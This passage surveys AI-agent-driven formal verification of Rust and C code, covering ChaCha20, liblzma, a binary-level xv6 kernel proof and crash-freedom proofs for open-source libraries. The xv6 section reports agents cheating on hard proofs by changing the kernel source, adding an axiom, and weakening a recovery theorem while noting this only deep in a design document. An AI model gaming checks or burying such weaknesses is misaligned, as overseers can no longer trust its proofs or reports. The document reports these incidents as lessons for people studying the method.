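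*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such lemma statements help on other Rust systems. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 92% of 460 tasks when it could use the statements of human-written helper lemmas, and on 87% without them. On the hardest project, it proved only 41% of the tasks without them, at an average cost of $96 each. A good set of lemmas seems to matter most in difficult projects. In the 11-hour run, CryptoProver had to invent the lemmas about curve points but could use existing ones about arithmetic.

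Shorter proofs may also be harder to maintain. In the separate run, the agent used the solver for nonlinear arithmetic (products of unknown numbers) 409 times, compared with 92 in the human version. No algorithm can settle all such questions about integers, so the solver relies on trial and error and may run out of time after a small change to the code. When it does, its error message does not show which step failed. In one file, the human authors had avoided this by writing out a long series of small steps. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation's verification programme, Tegmark (2026) accordingly assigns people the tasks of writing the specifications and checking the agents' proofs for readability, maintainability and performance.

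Sun and colleagues expect a large reduction in human effort but say their figures do not measure it. They also tuned the prompts and gates on Curve25519-dalek, so a library the system has not seen could be harder to verify.

### The transfer to ChaCha20

Sun and colleagues also tested CryptoProver on a second library, RustCrypto's implementation of ChaCha20, a cipher that the censorship-circumvention tool Shadowsocks uses. Nobody had formally verified this implementation before. People wrote a specification from the published standard, RFC 8439, and checked it independently. With Opus 4.8, CryptoProver produced the proofs in a single round, which took 15 minutes and cost $4.14.

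ChaCha20 is much easier to verify than Curve25519-dalek. It mixes sixteen 32-bit words by adding, rotating and combining them bit by bit, so the proof doesn't need any theory of curves. Verus reported 13 verified items, compared with 2,031 for the larger library. The test shows that the method works on a second library, but gives little evidence of how well it would work on another difficult one.

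The proof covers only the portable version of the code. RustCrypto's library also has versions for particular processors, which use SIMD instructions to process several words at once. According to *chacha20 0.10.0*, RustCrypto's documentation for the release just before the verified one, computers with Intel-type processors use one of these faster versions by default. It takes about 1.6 processor cycles per byte, compared with about 5 for the portable version. An ordinary PC therefore usually encrypts data with code that CryptoProver did not verify, and switching to the verified code reduces the speed to about a third. Verifying the faster versions would require a machine model of the SIMD instructions, as in the SymCrypt project.

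Neither of CryptoProver's proofs covers timing. RustCrypto designed all versions of its ChaCha20 code to take the same time whatever the key, but Verus checked only that the portable version computes the right bytes.

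## The liblzma decoder and the xv6 kernel: proofs about source code and about machine code

The SymCrypt and Curve25519-dalek projects verified Rust, whose compiler already checks which part of a program owns each value. Two other projects verified programs written in C, which has no such check. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to verify decoder functions from liblzma, the C library behind the xz compression tools. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) uses agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching operating systems. Neither program was written with proofs in mind. Both teams used Claude Code and the proof assistant Rocq, but the liblzma theorems are about C source code and the xv6 theorem is about the compiled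 machine code.

### Separation logic

Suppose a C program stores 1 at address p and then 2 at address q. Whether p still holds 1 depends on whether p and q are the same address. An ordinary proof about 20 pointers might have to settle this for all 190 pairs.

Separation logic avoids the problem by treating each fact about memory as something a piece of code can own. The claim p ↦ 1 means that address p contains 1 and only the owner of the claim may use that address. The symbol ∗ joins claims about separate memory. If a program owns p ↦ 1 ∗ q ↦ 5 and stores 2 at q, it then owns p ↦ 1 ∗ q ↦ 2, with no separate argument needed to show that p still contains 1. A function's contract lists only the memory the function needs, and whatever else the caller owns stays the same during the call. Freeing a block uses up the claim to it, as with the permissions in Verus.

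Claims can also pass between processor cores. Kaashoek and Zeldovich give the example of a counter that several cores increase. The processor may need three steps for this: load the number, add one and store the result. If two cores both load 5, both store 6, and one increase is lost. A lock prevents this, and in the proof, the lock owns the counter whenever no core holds the lock. The lock's invariant is

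∃v. lock ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ P) ∨ v = 1),

where P is the claim to the counter. The lock's own memory always contains 0 or 1, and if it contains 0, P belongs to the lock. To acquire the lock, a core writes 1 and reads the old value in a single indivisible step. If the old value was 0, the core takes P. If it was 1, another core has P, so this one tries again. A core must give P back to release the lock.

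While a core owns P, the proof of its code can treat the three steps as if no other core existed. A general theorem guarantees that if all the code follows the ownership rules, the combined system is correct for every order in which the cores might act.

### A proof about C source

Each instruction in LZMA-compressed data either adds a byte to the output or copies earlier output, given a distance to go back and a length. If the output so far is `ab`, a distance of 2 and a length of 6 extend it to `abababab`, so the copy reads bytes it has just written. The distance and length come from the file, so a missing check could let an attacker reach memory outside the decoder's buffer. If the input runs out in the middle of an instruction, the decoder saves its state and continues at the next call.

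Shlyakhtun and colleagues used the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), which brings C code into Rocq. A tool translates the code into Clight, a simpler form of C that the verified compiler CompCert uses internally. VST formally defines each step of a Clight program's execution. The definition provides no next step for an invalid memory access, so a program that attempts one gets stuck.

Each function's theorem assumes that the function's precondition holds and that the functions it calls meet their contracts. It guarantees that the function never gets stuck and that, if the function returns, its result agrees with a model, a separate Rocq program that defines the right answer. The theorem does not guarantee that the function returns, so a decoder that looped forever on a malicious file could still satisfy it.

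The model itself could be wrong, so before the main proofs the team ran the C code in a debugger, recorded the decoder's state before and after each call, and compared the results with the model. These tests led to six corrections.

The agents proved 22 theorems about decoder functions and five about supporting functions, such as one that copies buffers. The theorems do not cover the compression code, the integrity checks or the code that reads the surrounding .xz file format. They also assume that the functions that allocate and free memory work correctly.

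Most of the proof covers one function, `lzma_decode`, which has 338 lines of C and a proof of 183,268 lines. The compiler replaces macros in the C code with longer code. One macro, which saves the decoder's state and returns, appears 32 times after this replacement, and the proof must show each time that the saved state is valid. The agents also copied their own work, so about 42% of the lines in 28 files that each prove one part of the function correct belong to blocks that recur word for word. Long proofs are slow to check, and a single file could take hours and up to 20 GB of memory, but repetition doesn't make a proof less reliable.

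The work took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. An agent typically added a few hundred proof steps before it ran out of context, and it left notes for the next session. The team built a tool that moves one open goal from a proof into its own file, so several agents could work on the same function at once. Shlyakhtun and colleagues did not measure human effort or cost, so their results do not show how much labour the agents saved.

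### What people kept control of

People wrote and reviewed the models and contracts. Each proving agent could edit only one proof file and could not change any definition or theorem statement. If an agent found a goal impossible to prove, it had to explain why and propose a correction without applying it.

This happened in the proof about LZMA2, a format that divides data into compressed and uncompressed chunks. The loop invariant allowed a state where the program was about to copy an uncompressed chunk while the decoder for compressed chunks was only half prepared. The agent could not finish its proof for that state. It argued from the C code that the state never occurs, because the program starts preparing that decoder only when it reads a compressed chunk's header. The person responsible for the specification agreed and approved a stronger invariant. Agents then had to prove the new condition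 at nine places in the code.

CryptoProver requires a machine-checked counterexample for such a report, but the liblzma agents sent their reports to a person. A person can also judge an argument like this one, in which the desired fact is true but the invariant is too weak to imply it. However, someone who understands the code has to be available whenever an agent gets stuck.

### The gap between the source and the program that runs

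The theorems are about a modified version of liblzma. VST does not support `goto` and some other features of C, and the original decoder can jump into the middle of a loop, so Shlyakhtun and colleagues rewrote these parts. They acknowledge that the theorems apply to the distributed library only if its source is equivalent to the rewritten version, which they have not proved.

The proof work also exposed undefined behaviour, meaning an operation whose result the C standard does not define. liblzma accepts a null pointer when a caller has no input. In one path, the decoder then adds zero to this pointer and later subtracts one null pointer from another. The version of the standard the team used defines neither operation. Compilers usually produce the expected zero, but the standard allows them to assume that undefined behaviour never occurs and optimize the program accordingly. The precondition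 of `lzma_decode` excludes this call, so the theorem does not show that it is safe.

In another place, liblzma's programmers knowingly broke the C standard by calculating an address one element before the start of an array. They explain in a comment that this is fine because the program never reads that element. CompCert permits such an address as long as the program doesn't use it to access memory, so the proof still covers this code. Other compilers follow their own rules, so anyone who compiles liblzma with one of them has to trust that it gives the program the same meaning as Clight does.

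### The xz backdoor

In 2024, someone inserted a backdoor into liblzma (CVE-2024-3094). Shlyakhtun and colleagues note that the attack used the library's build and release process and did not depend on a memory-safety flaw.

A proof of memory safety would not have ruled out this backdoor, because code can give access to anyone with the attacker's key while reading and writing only its own memory. Ruling it out requires a specification of what the program may do, such as the models for the decoder functions.

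Even a complete specification would not be enough if the proof covered only the source code. An attacker who controls the build can leave the verified source files untouched and add malicious code to the compiled library. A proof about the compiled library is harder to evade, because adding instructions changes the bytes that the theorem is about. The recipient still has to check that the installed file contains exactly those bytes.

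### A proof about the compiled kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the xv6 binary. The kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly code compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. The theorem is about what happens when a computer starts with the exact bytes of the kernel and of the disk image that holds the first user programs.

The proof uses a model of that computer. RISC-V International, which maintains the processor standard, publishes a formal specification of a single core in the Sail language. The specification describes how a core fetches each instruction, translates addresses and responds to interrupts. The researchers combined eight copies of this core with their own models of shared memory, a disk, serial ports, an interrupt controller and power failures.

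With this approach, nobody has to trust the compiler, assembler or linker, because no theorem depends on what the C code means. If one of these tools made a harmful mistake, the binary would contain the wrong instructions and the proof would fail. seL4's binary guarantee instead uses one proof about the C code and another that connects the C code to the binary.

For example, the kernel has a table of processes with 360 bytes per entry. To find an entry's number, the C code divides its distance from the start of the table by 360. Division is slow, so the compiler GCC first uses a simple shift to divide by 8. To divide the result by 45, it multiplies by a huge constant and keeps the lowest 64 bits. The constant is the inverse of 45, meaning that 45 times the constant leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴.

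With 8-bit numbers, the constant would be 165, because 45 × 165 = 7,425 = 29 × 256 + 1. Entry 3 starts 1,080 bytes into the table, and 1,080 / 8 = 135. Then 135 × 165 = 22,275 = 87 × 256 + 3, so the lowest 8 bits are the right answer, 3. The method works only for exact multiples of 45. A proof about the C code would rely on GCC to apply the method correctly, whereas the xv6 proof shows that these instructions compute the right number.

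Users still have to trust the machine model, Rocq's kernel, the tool that translates Sail into Rocq, and a script that copies the binary into Rocq. A binary-level proof also breaks easily, because a small change to the source can move code throughout the binary and invalidate many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proofs 26 times for new versions of xv6. For the 25 updates they could measure, an agent needed a median of 35 minutes and two prompts, and the longest update took 12.2 hours. They doubt that human proof engineers would want to repair the proofs after every compilation.

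### The theorem about "echo hello world"

The main theorem restricts what the system can print on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages, for example when memory runs out. The theorem also covers combinations of commands and files that survive a restart. If the user saves the word `again` in a file and restarts the computer, searching that file for the letter `a` must print `again` or an error.

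To produce a correct answer, the kernel has to find the right program on the disk, load it, share the processor cores among processes and deliver the output. The theorem about the console therefore depends on a theorem that the kernel's invariants always hold. The kernel theorem rules out errors such as freeing memory twice or jumping to an arbitrary address, and it guarantees that the file system stays consistent if the power fails at any point.

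The user can also run programs that nobody has verified. For these, the proof covers every instruction a program could execute and shows that either the program stays within its own memory or control returns to the kernel at a known address. One instruction surprised the researchers because it lets an ordinary program put a core to sleep. This is safe because the next timer interrupt wakes the core.

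A malicious program file also cannot crash the kernel by requesting so much memory that its addresses run into a page reserved for the kernel. The kernel has to find a physical page for each page the program requests. Reaching the reserved address would require owning more physical memory than the machine has, which contradicts the ownership claims.

If the user overwrites the command shell with `echo xx > /sh`, the theorem no longer restricts the console output, but the kernel's own guarantees still hold. A verified sandbox lets the user run an unverified program without permanently losing the restriction on output. The program can print anything, including a fake prompt, so the output is unrestricted until the next restart. It can change only files that are already open when it starts.

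The final theorem makes the work easier to review. Its statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of the Sail model. The agents also wrote contracts for the kernel's individual functions, but readers do not have to trust these, because Rocq rejects the final proof if two of them conflict. liblzma's 22 theorems are not combined into one final theorem, and VST's function theorems do not by themselves show that separately maintained contracts are compatible. The contracts for liblzma therefore need closer review.

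### Bugs in xv6 and in the hardware model

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program `grep`. They also found a bug in the Sail model and another in the tool that translates Sail into Lean.

| Component | Flaw | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| File system | Released a deleted file's disk record too early | Two processes could leave the record unusable until the next restart |
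| File system | Allowed access through deleted directories | The kernel could crash |
| File system | Let the count of a file's names overflow | Deleting a name could crash the kernel |
| File system | Did not log a partly completed write | The file's old contents could reappear |
| Scheduler | Turned interrupts back on too early | A core could go to sleep although a process was ready |
| Program loading | Did not clear old instructions from a cache | A program could execute another program's instructions |
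| Process table | Changed a process's parent without the right lock | Other cores could access the field at the same time |
| Serial port | Let two routines send output without coordination | The port's buffer could overflow |
| Startup code | Did not turn on a required processor feature | The kernel could not handle the resulting interruptions |
| `kill` command | Marked an unused process slot when given the number 0 | A later process died as soon as it started |
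| `grep` | Mistook a line of 1,023 or more bytes for the end of the input | The search stopped without warning |
| Sail model | Could restore a deleted page-table entry | A program could regain access to freed memory |
| Sail's Lean translator | Evaluated both sides of "and" and "or" every time | The Lean version of the processor could behave wrongly |

Tracking ownership in the proofs exposed several of these. The code that changed a process's parent held a lock, but the proof tied ownership of the parent field to a different lock. Each of the two serial port routines passed its own proof because that proof assumed the routine owned the port. The conflict appeared only when the agents combined the proofs, because the final theorem could not give both routines ownership of the port.

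The startup bug had escaped notice because developers had tested xv6 only on the emulator QEMU, which turns the required feature on by default. The RISC-V standard leaves it off, so a proof based on the standard had to cover that case.

The bug in the Sail model was in the trusted computing base, but it was discovered because it made a correct kernel impossible to verify. An error that makes the modelled hardware better behaved than real hardware is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds. The researchers' first disk model had such an error: it handled requests strictly in order, while QEMU's disk can reorder them. They found this by running 77 small test programs on QEMU, a RISC-V circuit board and a simulated processor, and checking whether the model allowed each result. The disk tests ran only on QEMU. The tests revealed 35 discrepancies, many of them harmless.

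### 102 days of work with agents

The project took 102 days, including the time spent developing the proof framework. The complete proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated about 331,000 of them, and agents wrote the rest. Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also paid for rented servers. seL4 and its proof tools took about 20 person-years. No earlier verified kernel had included a complete Unix-like environment, so the agents had no finished proof of this kind to adapt.

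The two researchers wrote 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day. Half had 13 words or fewer, such as an instruction to finish the proof for one function. The long prompts concerned design, where the agents were weak. In the file-system proofs, the agents at first described every operation in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became too long to handle. The agents could finish the proofs once the researchers made them introduce abstract files and directories. On three problems, the researchers needed three attempts to find a workable approach, and they learned from the failed attempts what they had not yet understood.

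The agents also looked for ways around difficult proofs. One agent could not prove that the function that creates a file's disk record was correct, so it changed the kernel's source. The researchers noticed because the agent had no permission to upload the change to the official version. In another attempt, an agent added an axiom, but an automatic report of all axioms revealed it. The proof had been impossible because of the first bug in the table, so an agent's attempt to cheat can be a clue that the code is wrong.

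A more serious problem was in an early version of a theorem about recovery after a power failure. This version assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it guaranteed nothing about a disk that had been in use. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it. They learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished. As with the weakened CertiCoq theorem, Rocq had accepted the proof.

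An agent later translated the whole development from Rocq to Lean, which halved its length and made it about five times faster to check. Checking the Rocq version takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

### Limits of the xv6 theorem

The theorem covers only safety, meaning that the system never does anything forbidden. It does not guarantee progress, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output. The kernel can still stop deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as space for records of open files.

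The theorem also does not rule out one process learning another's secrets, and xv6 has no equivalent of seL4's confidentiality theorem. The kernel prevents programs from corrupting its memory, but a program might still infer something about another process from what the kernel lets it observe.

The theorem also applies only to the model of shared memory that Kaashoek and Zeldovich chose. Processors can delay or reorder memory operations to save time. Suppose one core writes a message and then sets a flag to announce it. In the model, the two writes always take effect in that order, although another core may perform its own reads out of order. The ordinary RISC-V rules also let a processor reorder the writes unless the program contains an instruction that forbids it, so the theorem does not cover RISC-V processors that reorder writes. xv6 may well run correctly on them, since its locks contain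 such instructions, but nobody has proved it.

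## Anthropic and Theorem: crash-freedom proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic and the firm Theorem proved that no input below a certain size can crash any of 239 test programs for 123 open-source libraries. This property is much simpler than the detailed theorem about one small kernel that the xv6 researchers spent 102 days on. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Nickolai Zeldovich, one of the two xv6 researchers, also co-wrote the account that Anthropic published. As with xv6, Rocq checks the proofs, and they are about compiled RISC-V code, so the theorems do not depend on the compiler.

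### Fuzz harnesses as ready-made specifications

For liblzma, people wrote and reviewed a model of the right answer for each function. Doing the same for 123 libraries would have taken an enormous amount of work, so Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed arbitrary input to a library to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service already runs such harnesses continuously for more than 1,000 open-source projects.

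In C, a harness is usually one function that receives a buffer and its size. The made-up example below tests a library function that adds up part of a message:

```c
uint32_t sum_record(const uint8_t *data, size_t size,
                    uint8_t off, uint8_t len) {
    uint8_t end = off + len;
    uint32_t sum = 0;
    if (end <= size)
        for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
            sum += data[off + i];
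    return sum;
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 2) return 0;
    sum_record(data, size, data[0], data[1]);
    return 0;
}
```

The harness contains most of what a specification needs. It always passes the buffer's true size, which, like a precondition, shows how a caller is supposed to use `sum_record`. The input determines `off` and `len`, so an attacker controls these values. The expected result is that the harness returns.

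Some harnesses contain assertions, and the theorem also excludes failed assertions, so proofs about these harnesses must show more. For example, a harness might compress its input, decompress the result and assert that it matches the original. A proof about this harness would show that decompression reverses compression for every input the proof covers, which is a functional property that nobody had to write in a formal language.

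According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted the harnesses into formal specifications automatically. The AI model that writes the proof therefore does not also determine what must be proved, which removes one opportunity to cheat.

However, the harness author's choices limit what a proof covers. For example, a public harness for cJSON, a small C library for the JSON data format, discards any input that doesn't end in a zero byte. A proof about that harness would not cover a program that passes cJSON text without the final zero, which could make the parser read past the end of the text.

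### From harness to theorem

The first step is to compile the harness and the library into one RISC-V program with memory-error detection turned on. Without detection, "no crash" would be a weak claim, because a processor stops a program only when it touches memory that the operating system has not given it. A write four bytes past the end of a buffer usually corrupts another variable in the same program, and the program keeps running.

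AddressSanitizer, the best-known detector, solves this by keeping a record of which bytes the program may use. It stores one extra byte for every eight bytes of memory. A 13-byte buffer gets two extra bytes. The first contains 0, meaning all eight bytes are usable, and the second contains 5, meaning only the first five are. The compiler inserts a check before each memory access, and the program stops if the check fails. When the program frees a block, the detector marks that block as unusable.

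Checks like these turn an overflow into a crash, so a proof that the program never crashes also shows that no check fails. But the proof covers only the errors that the checks can detect. AddressSanitizer, for example, does not detect an overflow from one field of a structure into the next, or a stray access that lands inside another valid buffer.

The second step is to describe the computer. The processor model defines what each RISC-V instruction does to the registers and memory. A model of a Linux process defines how the program starts and how the operating system handles its requests, such as those for more memory. EconoTimes reports that this model gives the program a single thread and a fixed memory budget.

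If B is the compiled program, the theorem has this form:

for every input x of fewer than 2²⁶ bytes, B exits normally when it runs on x in the model.

The limit of 2²⁶ bytes is 64 MiB.

In the third step, Claude wrote the proof and Rocq's kernel checked it. The proof cannot follow a loop pass by pass, because a large input may cause millions of passes. Claude has to find an invariant, as in the Verus example with `read_bytes`, but this time about registers and memory addresses. For `sum_record`, the invariant would have to specify which register contains `i`, that `i` is at most `len`, and that the next address to read is the start of the buffer plus `off + i`.

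### When a proof gets stuck

A proof of `sum_record` gets stuck at the memory access. The program reads `data[off + i]`, so the proof must show that `off + i` is less than `size`. It can use that `i` is less than `len` and that the test `end <= size` has passed. Those two facts would be enough if `end` were the true sum of `off` and `len`.

But `end` has only 8 bits, so the sum can wrap around, as it can in the faulty safeguard before `read_bytes`. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, and trying to prove it leads to a counterexample, such as a 100-byte input that starts with the bytes 250 and 10.

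In other cases the code is right and the proof lacks an argument, such as a stronger invariant. Claude had to work out whether the code or the proof was at fault. If it found a real bug, it patched the library and continued with the proof. Here, the patch would change the type of `end` to `size_t`, which can hold any sum of two 8-bit numbers.

OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and buffer overflows. One of the overflows, CVE-2026-56132, was in libexpat, an XML-parsing library that Python and many other programs use.

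Another bug appears only with an input of about 20 MB. A fuzzer is unlikely to find it however long it runs. Fuzzers are biased toward short inputs because the program processes them faster, and libFuzzer, one of the most widely used, by default creates none longer than 1 MiB. A proof has to cover inputs of every length, so a counter that overflows after ten million elements breaks the invariant just as it would if it overflowed after ten.

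The patches need more scrutiny than the proofs. Crash freedom is a weak property that even a library rejecting every input would satisfy. If Claude patched a bug by making the library reject some valid files, the proof would still pass, and might even be easier. In the xv6 project, an agent that could not finish a proof changed the kernel's source. Regression tests and maintainer review can catch a harmful patch, but the proof can catch one only if the patch violates an assertion in the harness.

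### Why 391 lines of C need 630,000 lines of proof

The accepted proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 750,000 per harness. For cJSON, 391 lines of C required about 630,000 lines of proof. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4.

Most of this difference comes from whether the proof is about the C source or the compiled program. A proof about C source can treat `sum += data[off + i]` as one step, but a proof about the compiled program has to account for each of the instructions that calculate the address, load the byte and add it, along with the detector's check.

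The binary also contains much more than cJSON because it is static, meaning that it includes all the library code it needs. The proof must cover the startup code, the routines that allocate and free memory, and the standard functions for copying and comparing text. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions. The xv6 kernel compiles to about 1.3 instructions per line, and at that rate 391 lines of cJSON code would produce only about 500 instructions. Even if the detector's checks multiplied that several times, cJSON's own code would be a small part of a binary of that size.

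These proofs have about 33 lines per instruction, compared with about 180 for the xv6 proof. The difference is plausible, since the xv6 proof has to show that a kernel running on several processor cores behaves correctly, while the library proofs mainly have to show that a single-threaded program does nothing illegal.

The extra lines make the proofs slower to check but, as with liblzma's repetitive proofs, are a poor measure of how much reasoning the AI model did.

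Some of the proof work can also be reused, because many of the 239 programs need the same routines for handling memory and text. If a lemma about such a routine holds wherever the routine is located in memory, it can be used in the proofs for other libraries, and only each library's own code needs new arguments. A lemma tied to fixed addresses would have to change for each binary.

### Two proofs of more than crash freedom

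The project also included two proofs of functional correctness. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's standard, RFC 1950. This proof rules out errors that a crash-freedom proof would allow, such as a decompressor that returns the wrong bytes.

The standard is precise enough to translate into a formal specification. A zlib file starts with two bytes that, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31. A common pair is 120 and 156, which gives 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876 = 31 × 996. The file ends with a checksum of the original data. To compute it, a program keeps two running totals, a and b, which start at 1 and 0. For each byte, it adds the byte to a and then adds a to b, taking both totals modulo 65,521. For the text "abc", whose bytes are 97, 98 and 99, a goes from 1 to 98, 196 and 295, and b ends at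 98 + 196 + 295 = 589. A correct implementation must compute the correct totals for every possible input.

This proof covered code for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, and used a processor model written by an AI system. A new model like this is part of the trusted computing base but, unlike the official RISC-V specification, has no record of use by others. Someone therefore has to test it against real hardware, as the SymCrypt and xv6 teams did with their models.

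The second proof was about an interpreter for a subset of Python, generated in Rust. Claude used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard version of Python. Python has no official formal specification, so this description could be wrong.

To check it, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. That leaves roughly 850 programs that behaved differently. Because the proof ties the new interpreter to the formal description, a difference from CPython generally points to a mistake or omission in the description. The comparison is a test rather than a proof, and random programs may rarely combine unusual features the way a person would.

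A proof about source code can also miss bugs in the software that the code depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program needs. Fuzzing another verified implementation of zlib, written in Lean, exposed the overflow. The proof about zlib was valid, but it did not cover the runtime. A proof about the whole binary would have had to cover the runtime, because the binary contains it.

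### Limits of the crash-freedom theorems

Each condition in the theorem leaves out some situations in which people use these libraries.

| Condition | What the theorem does not cover |
|---|---|
| The input has fewer than 2²⁶ bytes | Larger files, such as long videos or big archives |
| The program has one thread | Errors that occur when two threads use the same data at once |
| The binary is static | Programs that load the library separately when they start |
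| The memory budget is fixed | Errors that occur when memory runs out at a different point |
| The harness makes the calls | Functions the harness never calls, and other ways of calling the ones it does |
| Claude may have patched the code | The original version, if it needed a patch |

A model with a fixed memory budget covers only the failures that occur with exactly that budget. On a machine with less memory, a request that always succeeds in the model can fail. The program then has to clean up and stop safely, using code that programmers seldom test.

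Users still have to trust the compiler, because the theorem is about a different binary from the one they typically run. It covers a RISC-V binary with memory-error detection, while users typically run a version for another processor and leave out the detection because it slows programs down. Zellic, a security firm, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with a different C library. The proof is still good evidence about the version they run, since both versions come from the same source code and most memory errors in that source would appear in both.

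Outsiders can recheck only part of the result. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, the specifications for targets it could not prove, and trusted components that were not public before. Anthropic has invited others to verify them. Withholding proofs for patched libraries may protect people who still use the old versions, because a patch shows an attacker where the bug is. But others then have to trust Anthropic that the proofs for those libraries exist and that the patches are harmless.

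The 123 libraries are at most about an eighth of the projects in OSS-Fuzz, and they may be easier to prove than the rest. The result therefore does not give a success rate for open-source software in general.

### Moving the proofs to ordinary PCs

Zellic and its partner V12 are trying to prove properties of binaries closer to what people run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked Lean proof about a complete x86 program that includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip believes it is the first published proof to cover such a program from start to exit. The project began in mid-September 2026 and uses AI models guided by human experts.

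The main difficulty is that glibc runs a lot of code before the program's own code begins. The Anthropic project used musl, a simpler C library. On x86, glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before `main` as musl does on RISC-V. It also contains several versions of common functions and selects one to suit the processor.

For example, `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four branches in musl. The version that glibc selected on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and it uses AVX-512 instructions, which process many bytes at once. Since glibc calls `strcmp` while starting up, even a program that never compares text needs a proof about `strcmp`.

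The theorem covers every run of the program under certain assumptions. The processor must match the one in Zellic's development machine, the operating system must never refuse a request for memory, and nothing outside the process may interfere with it. On a different processor, glibc might select another `strcmp`, and the proof would not apply. The theorem also allows the program to get stuck or crash during startup, though it limits what the program can do before then, such as what it may print. If a run reaches `main`, it must end in the specified way.

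Zellic's theorem, like Anthropic's, is about a static binary with one thread. Zellic has removed two of the differences from ordinary software, the processor and the C library, but the others remain. The published work is a research preview with proofs about a few binaries, far fewer than Anthropic's work covers.

### Theorem's estimate for the Nix package collection

Theorem has also estimated what it would take to extend this kind of proof to the package collection of Nix, a system for installing software. The collection has more than 100,000 packages, from small utilities to web browsers. The estimate assumes that recent progress keeps doubling at a steady rate.

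Going from 123 libraries to 100,000 packages is about an 800-fold increase, or almost ten doublings. That would take about two and a half years if the number of packages that the same effort can cover doubled every three months, and about ten years if it doubled every year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate.

The rise in VeriContest scores during 2026 and the SymCrypt team's speedup make rapid doubling believable. But both results cover short periods, and the VeriContest problems are much easier than most packages.

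Packages also vary in size much more than the doubling calculation accounts for. Heiser's rule of thumb for seL4 is that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If something similar were true of binary size, a program with 1.8 million instructions would take 10,000 times as much work as one with 18,000, which is more than 13 doublings for a single program. The rule may be too pessimistic here, because a crash-freedom specification does not grow with the program and the proof can treat functions separately. Still, the last few thousand packages could take more work than all the others together.

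Some obstacles would remain even if proofs took far less effort to produce. A browser uses many threads, and a proof method for single-threaded code doesn't handle them. Many packages also have no fuzz harness to serve as a ready-made specification. An AI system can write a harness, but a person must then judge whether it calls the right functions in a realistic way.

Fixing the bugs would also be a large task. Hundreds of bugs in 123 libraries is an average of at least 1.6 per library. At that rate, 100,000 packages would need more than 160,000 fixes, and programs that haven't had years of fuzzing probably contain more bugs than those in OSS-Fuzz. The number would be lower because many packages are very small or share code. Even so, maintainers would have to review the patches, and their reviewing speed does not double every few months.

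The estimate is therefore most believable for small, single-threaded libraries that already have a harness, and much less believable for the whole collection. A large gain in security does not require complete coverage, because a few hundred libraries handle much of the untrusted input on the internet. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used codebases of fewer than 200,000 lines and making concrete plans to get people to adopt the verified code. For larger codebases, it also recommends other defences that can deliver results sooner.

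### Barriers to adopting verified code

Past verification projects often required developers to change how they worked. seL4's users had to build on a new kernel, and HACL*'s developers wrote code in a special language. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, argues that verification tools are so hard to use and understand that they have had no noticeable effect on the wider software engineering culture. Hansen thinks AI systems that write all the proofs won't change this by themselves, because working engineers must also know that provably correct code is possible and be comfortable enough with it to ask for it.

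Anthropic and Theorem's method avoids part of this problem. A maintainer can keep the existing C code and compiler, and doesn't have to learn Rocq to benefit from a bug fix. Hansen's objection still applies to the proofs, because a maintainer who doesn't understand the theorem can't tell when a change to the library makes it irrelevant, for example when a new feature adds a function that no harness calls.

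Libraries also change constantly, and each new version needs a new proof. Langley explains why this used to take so much work in *We have proof automation now*, a July 2026 essay about proofs in Lean. In principle, any proof will do if the statement is correct, but engineers also had to organize proofs so that they could repair them after the code changed and so that checking them didn't use too much memory. Langley expects AI to make planning for repairs much less important, because a model can write a new proof instead of repairing the old one.

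The xv6 project supports this, since its agents repeatedly updated the proofs for new versions of the kernel. A library's maintainers would need to have the proof updated for every release, or it would soon apply only to an old version. They could check the proof in the automatic tests that run before a release, but someone would have to supply the computing power and deal with any failures.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the property they proved. Keles credits Anthropic and Theorem with stating their limits and trusted components. But a package labelled "verified" could have a proof about only one function in a patched RISC-V build, and a buyer couldn't tell that from the label.

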